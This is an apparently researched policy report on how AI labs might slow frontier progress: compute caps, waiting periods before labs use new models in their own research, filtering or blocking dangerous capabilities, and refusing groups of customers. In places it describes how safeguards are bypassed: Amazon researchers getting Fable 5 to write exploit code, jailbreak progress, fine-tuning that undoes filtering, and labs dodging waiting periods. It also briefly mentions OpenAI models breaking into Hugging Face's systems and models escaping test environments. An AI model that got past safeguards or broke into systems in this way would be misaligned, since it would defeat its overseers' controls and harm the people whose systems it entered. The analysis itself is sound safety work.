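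They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capabilities as AI systems build better AI systems. In the hypothetical company, going from 64% to 15% would cut the compute for capabilities research by a factor of about 4.3, which is more than the cut in the table. This would limit how many experiments researchers and their AI agents could run and how large a model they could train. The cap would continue to limit research every month, whereas a postponed training run can make up some of the delay by using research done in the meantime.

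However, the 15% cap would not hold research at a fixed level, because total compute at frontier labs is growing. If the hypothetical company's total grew 4.3 times, its capabilities researchers would have as much compute under the cap as they had before it. To keep research equally constrained, a lab would have to lower the percentage or cap the absolute amount.

Larsen and Dean published their proposal quickly because they considered it urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. The one-year figure is best treated as a sign that a lasting cut in experiments could matter far more than delaying a single training run. It cannot be compared directly with Lifland's figure of two to three days, which is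 for one postponement by one company and uses a different milestone.

Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved accordingly. OpenAI slowed Astra and Anthropic delayed pretraining until their safeguards met a higher standard, which resembles this approach. Lifland favors caps on research compute instead.

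The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can judge when safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks contested judgments about blocking models are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. A compute cap mainly requires a lab to count and classify its chip use, although independent auditors would need to check the figures. But a cap slows harmless research along with dangerous research, and it would let a lab train a dangerous model if the run fit within its share. A lab could use both a cap to slow research generally and thresholds to stop particular runs.

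The full one-year delay would hold worldwide only if every lab that could otherwise start an intelligence explosion within that year adopted the cap or faced an equivalent limit. Amodei's figures suggest that these labs include all the leading American ones and the strongest Chinese developers, whose models he says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind American models. If only the leading lab adopted the cap, the delay could last only until its nearest competitor caught up.

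## Keeping new models out of the lab's own research

A lab can also keep its staff and compute unchanged but set a waiting period before its researchers use a new model to build more capable ones. How much this slows the lab depends on how much its models contribute to its research.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models, which may then be better at improving the generation after that. Amodei, whom Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, treats it as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and make the calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, which Amodei calls "full RSI", models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He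 thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the process has no single starting moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point when humans are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner.

Much of the speed-up comes from what Anthropic has called "compute multipliers", techniques that get more capability out of the same training compute. A model that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results helps researchers find more of them. The lab then uses these techniques to train its next model, which is a better research assistant than the last.

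Two things slow the feedback loop between better models and faster research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a better AI assistant does not give them more. They also find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the safety evaluator METR, estimates how much help researchers would need to double a lab's overall pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that techniques alone would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because capability also depends on training compute. She widens this range to two to three times to allow for uncertainty. If researchers' labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because improvements get harder to find, she guesses that the labor speed-up needed today is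 about ten times.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help far more than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models speed them up about 12 times, which fits her guess, although people are not very good at judging their own productivity.

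### How much faster progress already is

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

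Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

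The public could not easily have seen this acceleration, because it is clear only when unreleased models are included. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Still, Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own.

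The assessment's main weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can examine the index scores, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest, including its reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

METR studied one company, and its estimate may not hold for other labs. Cotra's reasoning also suggests that a lab could get real help from AI without seeing it in an index. On her assumptions, doubling every researcher's output would raise the overall pace by only about 20% to 30%, and noise in benchmark scores could easily hide an increase of that size. A waiting period would slow a lab like Anthropic more than one whose models contribute little to its research.

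### Anthropic's rule and the proposed law

For 14 days after training ends, Anthropic will not use any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this waiting period an experiment and "a first small step". Staff can still test the new model, use it for safety research or write ordinary product code with it during that time.

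He proposes legislation that would impose an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days on a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". During that period, no one could use the model to enhance future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially.

Both versions are unclear about what counts as a new model. Anthropic does not say whether "the frontier" means its own best model or the best in the industry. If it means the industry's best, a model that beat Anthropic's previous one but not OpenAI's could go straight into research. Under the legal version, someone has to decide how much improvement is significant. Both versions also require separating capabilities research from other work, which is as hard here as it is for a compute cap.

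Anthropic adopted the rule when it was already close to meeting a threshold in its own safety framework. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the reason. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in the registration documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, though METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

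Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He also objects that Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for the industry but will not adopt them alone. Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

### What a wait takes away

During the waiting period, the lab continues its research with the best model that has already completed its own wait. The lab loses only the new model's advantage over that one.

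Suppose a lab needs 90 days to build its next model with help from its newest model, or 120 days with help from the previous one. If the lab waits 60 days before using the newest model, its researchers do half the work with the previous model in that time. They then switch to the newest model and finish the other half in 45 days. The job takes 105 days, so the wait delays the next model by 15 days.

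The loss from waiting is larger when models improve faster. If AI's contribution to research, meaning the progress it adds beyond what humans would achieve without it, doubles every 120 days, a wait of *L* days leaves a fraction 2^(−*L*/120) of that contribution. The 120-day figure is hypothetical and isn't based on any company's data.

| Waiting period | Contribution left if it doubles every 120 days | Contribution left if it doubles every 60 days |
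|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 92% | 85% |
| 60 days | 71% | 50% |
| 90 days | 59% | 35% |
| 270 days | 21% | 4% |

The last row corresponds roughly to the nine-month rule that the AI Futures Project suggested.

Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor to control the chain reaction. The comparison fits because a fixed wait has little effect while models improve slowly and a growing effect as they improve faster, so nobody has to detect the acceleration and tighten the rule. But a 14-day wait would have only a small effect. Even if AI's contribution to the lab's research doubled every 60 days, the lab would keep 85% of it.

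Losing 8% of AI's contribution would also slow overall progress by less than 8%, because human researchers still contribute. The AI Futures Project takes METR's findings to mean that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). At that level, and with a 120-day doubling time, a 14-day wait would reduce the overall pace by about 3% and a 60-day wait by about 12%. A year's worth of progress would then take about 12 days longer with the 14-day wait and about 50 days longer with the 60-day wait.

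This calculation holds AI's contribution at today's level, apart from the lag. In a real feedback loop the contribution keeps growing, and delaying researchers' access to new models also slows that growth. The next model arrives late because researchers had to use an older assistant, and then the lab delays its use too. The delays therefore accumulate over several generations of models.

### How long the modeled delays are

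Two published estimates try to measure this accumulation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence. Lifland estimates the delay to two earlier milestones: an AI that matches the top human researchers and fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
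|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates differ mostly because they measure the delay at different points. The earliest point is full automation of research, when fewer waits have accumulated and the delay is roughly the length of one wait. Under the 14-day rule, the delay is about twice as long by the time AI can do almost any office job, and longer still by the time superintelligence arrives. The figures are therefore fairly consistent, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because Gould and Bostock ran their calculation in the AI Futures Project's own model.

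Häggström makes a cruder calculation, in which all progress halts for 14 days at each new generation of Claude. He supposes that six more generations separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the waits would gain 84 days in total. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days, less than half of that, because research continues during the waits. Häggström adds that six generations may be a gross overestimate, in which case the waits would gain even less.

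These delays are all far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time, whether or not that would be enough. Lifland calls the 60 to 90 days helpful and recommends a longer period. He considers even the 14-day version non-negligible, partly because it lets a lab practice the technique. That practice may be the best argument for Anthropic's rule, since a lab that has already decided which research uses to allow could quickly lengthen the wait.

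Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and they rest on favorable assumptions. For the 60-to-90-day figure, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. For the 14-day figure, he assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

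The underlying model is uncertain too. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November at less than 4%, even in its most aggressive forecast. Lifland and colleagues then moved their forecasts much earlier, and now expect the full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

Changing one assumption can move the predicted dates by more than any of these waiting periods would. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a measured gain has real value outside the experiment. In that variant, the automation of white-collar work arrives in February 2029, or in June 2027 with the AI Futures Project's faster rate of improvement. The modeled delays are therefore useful mainly for comparing waiting periods of different lengths, and are much less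 reliable as forecasts of how many days a rule would gain.

Neither set of figures covers the case where one company waits and an equally advanced rival does not. Gould and Bostock examine a proposal for AI companies generally, and Lifland's longer figures concern a proposed law. His 14-day figures are based on Anthropic's own commitment, but a four-week delay at Anthropic would delay a milestone by four weeks worldwide only if no other lab reached it first.

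### Small updates and borrowed models

A lab could get around a waiting period by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a law covered any model that scored at least ten points higher on some index, and a lab gained three points with each update. If regulators compared each update with the one before, no update would have to wait. They could instead compare it with the last model that completed a wait, and then the fourth update would have to wait because it would be 12 points ahead.

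*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that works in this second way. The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The lab files a short digital fingerprint of each version's weights with an auditor, and that version's wait starts the same day. A lab that wrongly declares a model exempt faces a penalty.

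The lab may keep training the model while earlier versions wait. annawang considered banning this as well, but decided that a ban would give labs a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and that labs would accumulate better methods in the meantime and use them later. If a lab submits versions continually, its researchers always have a recent version, delayed by a fixed number of days. The illustration above assumes roughly this.

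annawang's version also bars more uses than Anthropic's does. During the wait, the lab may use the new model only for safety testing, with an exception for emergencies such as another model already causing damage. Anthropic's rule bars a purpose, so staff could have the new model improve a general software tool that capabilities researchers then use. A ban on nearly all internal use costs the lab more, since it also holds up product work and safety research that needs the new model's help. But an auditor could check it from access records without having to judge what each task was for.

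Anthropic's rule restricts Anthropic's use of its own new model. As worded, it doesn't prevent researchers from using a stronger model from OpenAI or Google while that model is held back. The proposed law would be harder to avoid in this way because it restricts what anyone can do with a new frontier model. Under a 60-day law, if OpenAI released a model 30 days after finishing it, Anthropic would have to wait another 30 days before using it in capabilities research.

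Borrowing is probably a modest loophole for now. It helps only if a competitor's public model is better than the best one the lab can already use, and the lab would have to send research secrets through the competitor's servers. The competitor could also forbid this in its terms of service. The lab could keep its secrets by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but the strongest of these models are some months behind. Much longer waits would widen the loophole, because a lab limited to its own nine-month-old models would find more of its competitors' models worth borrowing.

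The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the 60-day clock to start only when the lab releases the model to the public, as AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Patel argues that using a powerful model to build its successor is riskier than selling it, so a lab that does not trust its safeguards enough to sell the model should not use it to build the next one. His rule would stop a lab from building on a private model for months while everyone else had an older one. Outsiders could also easily see when the clock started.

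Selling a model carries different risks from using it in the lab's own research. A model may be unsafe to sell because criminals could use it to break into computers, even if the lab's researchers can use it safely. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic's pause on general releases would keep the affected models out of its capabilities research for as long as the pause lasted, plus 60 days. That would slow the company far more than its 14-day wait and give it a strong incentive to decide that its misuse filters were ready.

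## Leaving out or blocking dangerous capabilities

Instead of delaying a whole model, a lab can release it on schedule and hold back only the abilities that worry it most, such as breaking into computers or helping to design a virus.

A lab can leave out or block a dangerous capability in three ways. It can try to keep the model from learning the capability by filtering text about it out of the pretraining data. It can weaken the capability during later training, by giving the model no practice at it or by using "unlearning" methods that try to erase what the model has learned. Or it can leave the capability in place and block its use, by training the model to refuse or by running classifiers that stop a request or send it to a weaker model.

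A jailbreak can get past a block, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Unlearning doesn't depend on separate software, but a thief can usually reverse it with a little fine-tuning, which is extra training on a relatively small set of examples. Fine-tuning also reverses filtering, but more of it is needed because the model has to learn the material for the first time.

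The depth of a measure also affects which dangers it addresses. A classifier that screens customers' requests would have made no difference when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, because the models were running in an internal test. Making the model itself worse at hacking also reduces the danger inside the lab.

### What filtering removes

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about risky biology. They used another model to compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The filter kept training documents with fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the total, without further checks. A small classifier judged the rest, except in the strictest version of the filter, which dropped them all. Running the classifier took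 less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

The filtered models scored about as well as chance when they had to rate each possible answer to a biology question separately. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They also resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards they were compared with.

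Anthropic tried filtering on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models, one with the flagged text and one without it. The best filter cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that would score much higher.

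The experiment also showed that a filter is hard to judge in advance, so a lab may have to pay for a training run to learn whether its filter works. The most accurate classifier on synthetic test documents was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content. When the team added it to the filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions.

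Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, although some researchers had worried that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

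### How cheaply fine-tuning brings it back

Filtering is less durable than these results suggest. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of computing. Their own tests used models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 at most, even in the largest model.

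Finding the right data may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues say the datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. This obstacle is smaller for viral proteins because most of the sequences are public.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning slower. They filtered out medical documents but set some aside, and once every 50 training steps they adjusted the model to predict those documents worse. They measured how much medical text a model of about 1 billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered one.

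| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---:|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression meant that relearning took about 20 times as much training, but the two million tokens required were only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. With further fine-tuning, suppression also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

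A lab that keeps its weights private is safer from such attacks, because an attacker would usually have to steal the model first. Its bigger problem is that models can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But none of the defenses the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. They add that when dangerous information is easy to search for, an attacker could find it without the model.

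Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A lab could train a separate model for each group of users, but would have to pay for a full training run each time. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) get several versions from a single run by attaching a small module to the network for each sensitive field. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared network learns from them only part of the time. The lab can later switch the module off for most users and on for trusted ones.

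One training run with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, approximated five separately filtered models. The method worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It resisted fine-tuning much better than unlearning did, though the fine-tuning tests used only about half a million tokens.

### Holding down hacking skill in Claude Opus

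When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 for sale in April 2026, it disclosed that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities during training. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes those abilities as similar to the previous model's, although Opus 4.7 was more capable overall. This is consistent with the effort having worked, but comparing two different models can't show how much the effort contributed.

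Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on any cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5, released in July, still improved substantially at these tasks as it became more capable in general. Opus 5 comes close to the stronger Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but is far behind at turning them into working attacks.

Because Opus 5 was weaker at exploiting software flaws, Anthropic could block less. It lets customers use the model to search source code for flaws, and expected the model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks keeping models smaller and not training them on cyber tasks gains some time and helps defenders, but "won't work for long".

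### Fable 5 hands requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general sale in June with classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. It also found that Fable 5 with the classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

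Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these extra blocks a "safety margin" because a jailbreak that only just gets past the classifiers should still reach something harmless. Amazon researchers soon got past some of these extra blocks and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

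Their report led to the export controls that made Anthropic suspend the model on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. Before the model returned on July 1, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic had chosen the original safeguards itself, but it built the new classifier with the government while the controls were in force, so it is unclear whether Anthropic tightened its safeguards unilaterally.

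Anthropic does not expect any block to be perfect. At launch, it disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

Blocking a capability can also bring a release forward. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 at launch. It explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The block withheld one ability but let Anthropic sell the rest of a more powerful model sooner, which may add to the pressure on competitors.

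### Why virology separates better than hacking

Detailed knowledge of a virus comes from a small share of all documents, so a lab can find and remove much of it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge of this kind but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues hope filtering can also help against AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and they suggest removing papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage their work. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, this may help less than Chen and colleagues hope, because a model might not learn particular tricks but still be just as inclined to misbehave.

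Removing one subject also damages a model's knowledge of related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents raised a measure of error about a third as much on biology questions as on medical ones. Adding suppression lowered that ratio to about a seventh, because suppression did far more damage to medicine than to biology.

Dangerous biology knowledge may become harder to separate from a model's other abilities as models get better at reasoning. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they beat specialized protein models. Even if a filter removes dangerous facts from the training data, a strong model may be able to work some of them out from what remains.

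Hacking is harder to separate because much of it is ordinary programming skill. A model finds a vulnerability much as it finds any other bug, by reading code and working out what could go wrong. Opus 5 became good at finding flaws without training on cyber tasks, which fits this explanation. Its weakness at exploitation suggests that building attacks takes more specialized practice, which a lab can withhold. Roland and colleagues built a removable cybersecurity module, but it isolated knowledge from research papers while the shared network kept learning from general code, so it is not strong evidence that hacking skill is easy to separate.

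Skill at AI research is even closer to what labs sell, because customers pay for the same coding and analysis that researchers rely on. Anthropic blocks Fable models from only "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks", such as designing AI chips and building systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic also runs a classifier for this kind of work on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

These blocks may hinder competitors, but Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos 5 heavily for coding over the summer. A lab cannot remove the model's coding skill without spoiling the product, so to slow its own research it has to restrict how its staff use the model, for example with a waiting period.

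### What defenders and researchers lose

People who defend computer systems need many of the same abilities as attackers. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 sent routine work on detecting and investigating attacks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions is an average over all users, most of whom probably have little to do with security, so the rate for a security analyst could be far higher. Anthropic's checks on Opus 5 also cover files and search results that the model reads, so an attached document can cause a harmless question to be blocked.

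In biology, helpful and harmful work are just as hard to separate. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying toxic components of snake venom. In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and cut rerouted requests by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help with everyday health questions and more clinical work. But Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

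These users could still get an answer from a capable but weaker model, so they lost only the stronger model's advantage over it. Anthropic also narrowed the block within two months. If it had filtered the biology out of the pretraining data, it would have had to train the model further or build another one to reverse that. Blocking is therefore better when a lab is unsure where to draw the line or wants to make exceptions for vetted users. Filtering makes more sense for material that almost no legitimate customer needs.

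### When a competitor sells the missing capability

A block prevents misuse only if attackers can't get equally good help elsewhere. After the Amazon report, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but if its tests were sound, blocking those requests did very little to hinder attackers and inconvenienced programmers.

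Blocking an ability is more useful when only the leading model has it, but that advantage lasts only until a competitor offers the same ability with weaker safeguards. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to 12 months behind closed ones. With that gap, a block would give defenders up to a year to find and fix software flaws before attackers could download a comparable model. The same delay probably helps less in biology, which has no equivalent of a quick software patch.

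A block on customers' requests loses most of its value once a competitor offers the missing capability. Filtering and weakening can still be useful because they also limit the damage the lab's own model could do if it escaped from a test environment.

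## Refusing or limiting groups of customers

A lab that blocks a capability also takes it away from customers who would use it well. The lab can instead leave the capability in and decide who may buy it. This hardly slows the lab's own research, but it can keep a model from people who would misuse it, or keep the lab out of work that its leaders think is wrong.

### Where to draw the line

The simplest way for a lab to restrict its customers is by country. By 2025, Anthropic's terms already barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A lab can enforce such a rule by checking internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards. Customers get around it by signing up through a subsidiary in a permitted country or buying from a reseller with an account there. A rule based on ownership also covers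 subsidiaries, but it requires the lab to find out who owns each customer.

A lab can also refuse a whole sector, such as the police or the military. The refusal is easy to enforce when an agency buys directly, because the agency signs the contract in its own name. It is harder when another company builds the model into its product, as the data-analysis company Palantir did with Claude for the Pentagon.

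If the lab objects only to certain uses, it can sell to a customer under a contract that forbids them. It then has to trust the customer or monitor its use of the model. Software can often recognize a request to write malware, but a request to sort through phone records looks much the same whether or not the analyst has a warrant. Monitoring is harder if the customer reaches the model through another company's platform or has a contract that stops the lab from storing its data. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that OpenAI may limit its most permissive cybersecurity models in both situations.

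Finally, a lab can refuse access to anyone who hasn't proved who they are and why they need the model. Vetting gives the lab the most control, but someone can steal or lend an approved account, and an approved employee can turn dishonest. So the lab still has to watch how people use the model. Staged access usually starts with a small vetted group, which the lab enlarges as its safeguards improve.

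### Project Maven and police facial recognition

Technology companies refused customers before anyone sold large language models. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees protested, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, though Google's managers had hoped it would lead to much larger ones.

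Maven continued without Google. Palantir became a leading contractor, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon raised that limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. That July, Google and three other AI companies signed new Pentagon contracts.

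In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon halted police use of its product, Rekognition, for a year and later extended the halt indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs collected from the internet, kept selling to police departments, as did older specialists such as NEC and Idemia. Microsoft had no American police departments as customers for the technology, so it gave up no existing sales. The halts drew attention to the risk of misidentification but removed little of the supply. Five years later, Congress had still not passed the law Microsoft wanted.

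### Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned companies

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies under Chinese control anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that some firms had kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries. Although China was the main target, the rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in any unsupported region.

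Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate, and that Chinese developers could copy Claude's abilities through distillation.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). That was perhaps 2% to 6% of Anthropic's sales, which were then running at more than $5 billion a year. Earlier bans already covered customers inside China, so the new part was the ownership test. Semafor overlooks those bans when it calls this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Daily Tribune (2025) quotes a more careful description of the rule as the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI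 company.

Competitors soon tried to win the customers Anthropic had turned away. The Chinese developer Zhipu offered Claude users free credit to switch to its own model, and Alibaba and Baidu also sold alternatives. OpenAI did not serve customers in China either, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy from any American lab that did not restrict customers by ownership.

The rule therefore probably gave Chinese developers some extra revenue. They also had other ways to access Claude, so the rule couldn't reliably serve its purpose of keeping them from copying it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, partly through resellers. An ownership rule doesn't stop customers who lie about who they are, so the lab has to detect their accounts by how they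 behave.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The four contracts of July 2025 went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that each was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept such language. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

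The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law should decide how the military uses its software. Anthropic worried that the law permits too much. For example, American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls contractual limits like Anthropic's "entirely ordinary procedure" in defense deals. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, which would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million.

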